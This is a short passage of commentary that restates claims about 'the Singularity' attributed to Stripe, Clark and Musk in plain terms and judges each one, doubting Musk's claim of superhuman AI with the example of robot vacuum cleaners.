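These claims are easier to judge if we replace the word "Singularity" with its definition. Stripe's claim becomes "some business trends changed sharply around the start of 2026", which is plausible but not very newsworthy. Clark's becomes a forecast that AI will greatly speed up science within a few years, which people can check over that time. Musk's November post becomes "AI is now far better than the best humans in nearly every field", and the limited abilities of robot vacuum cleaners are one reason to doubt it.
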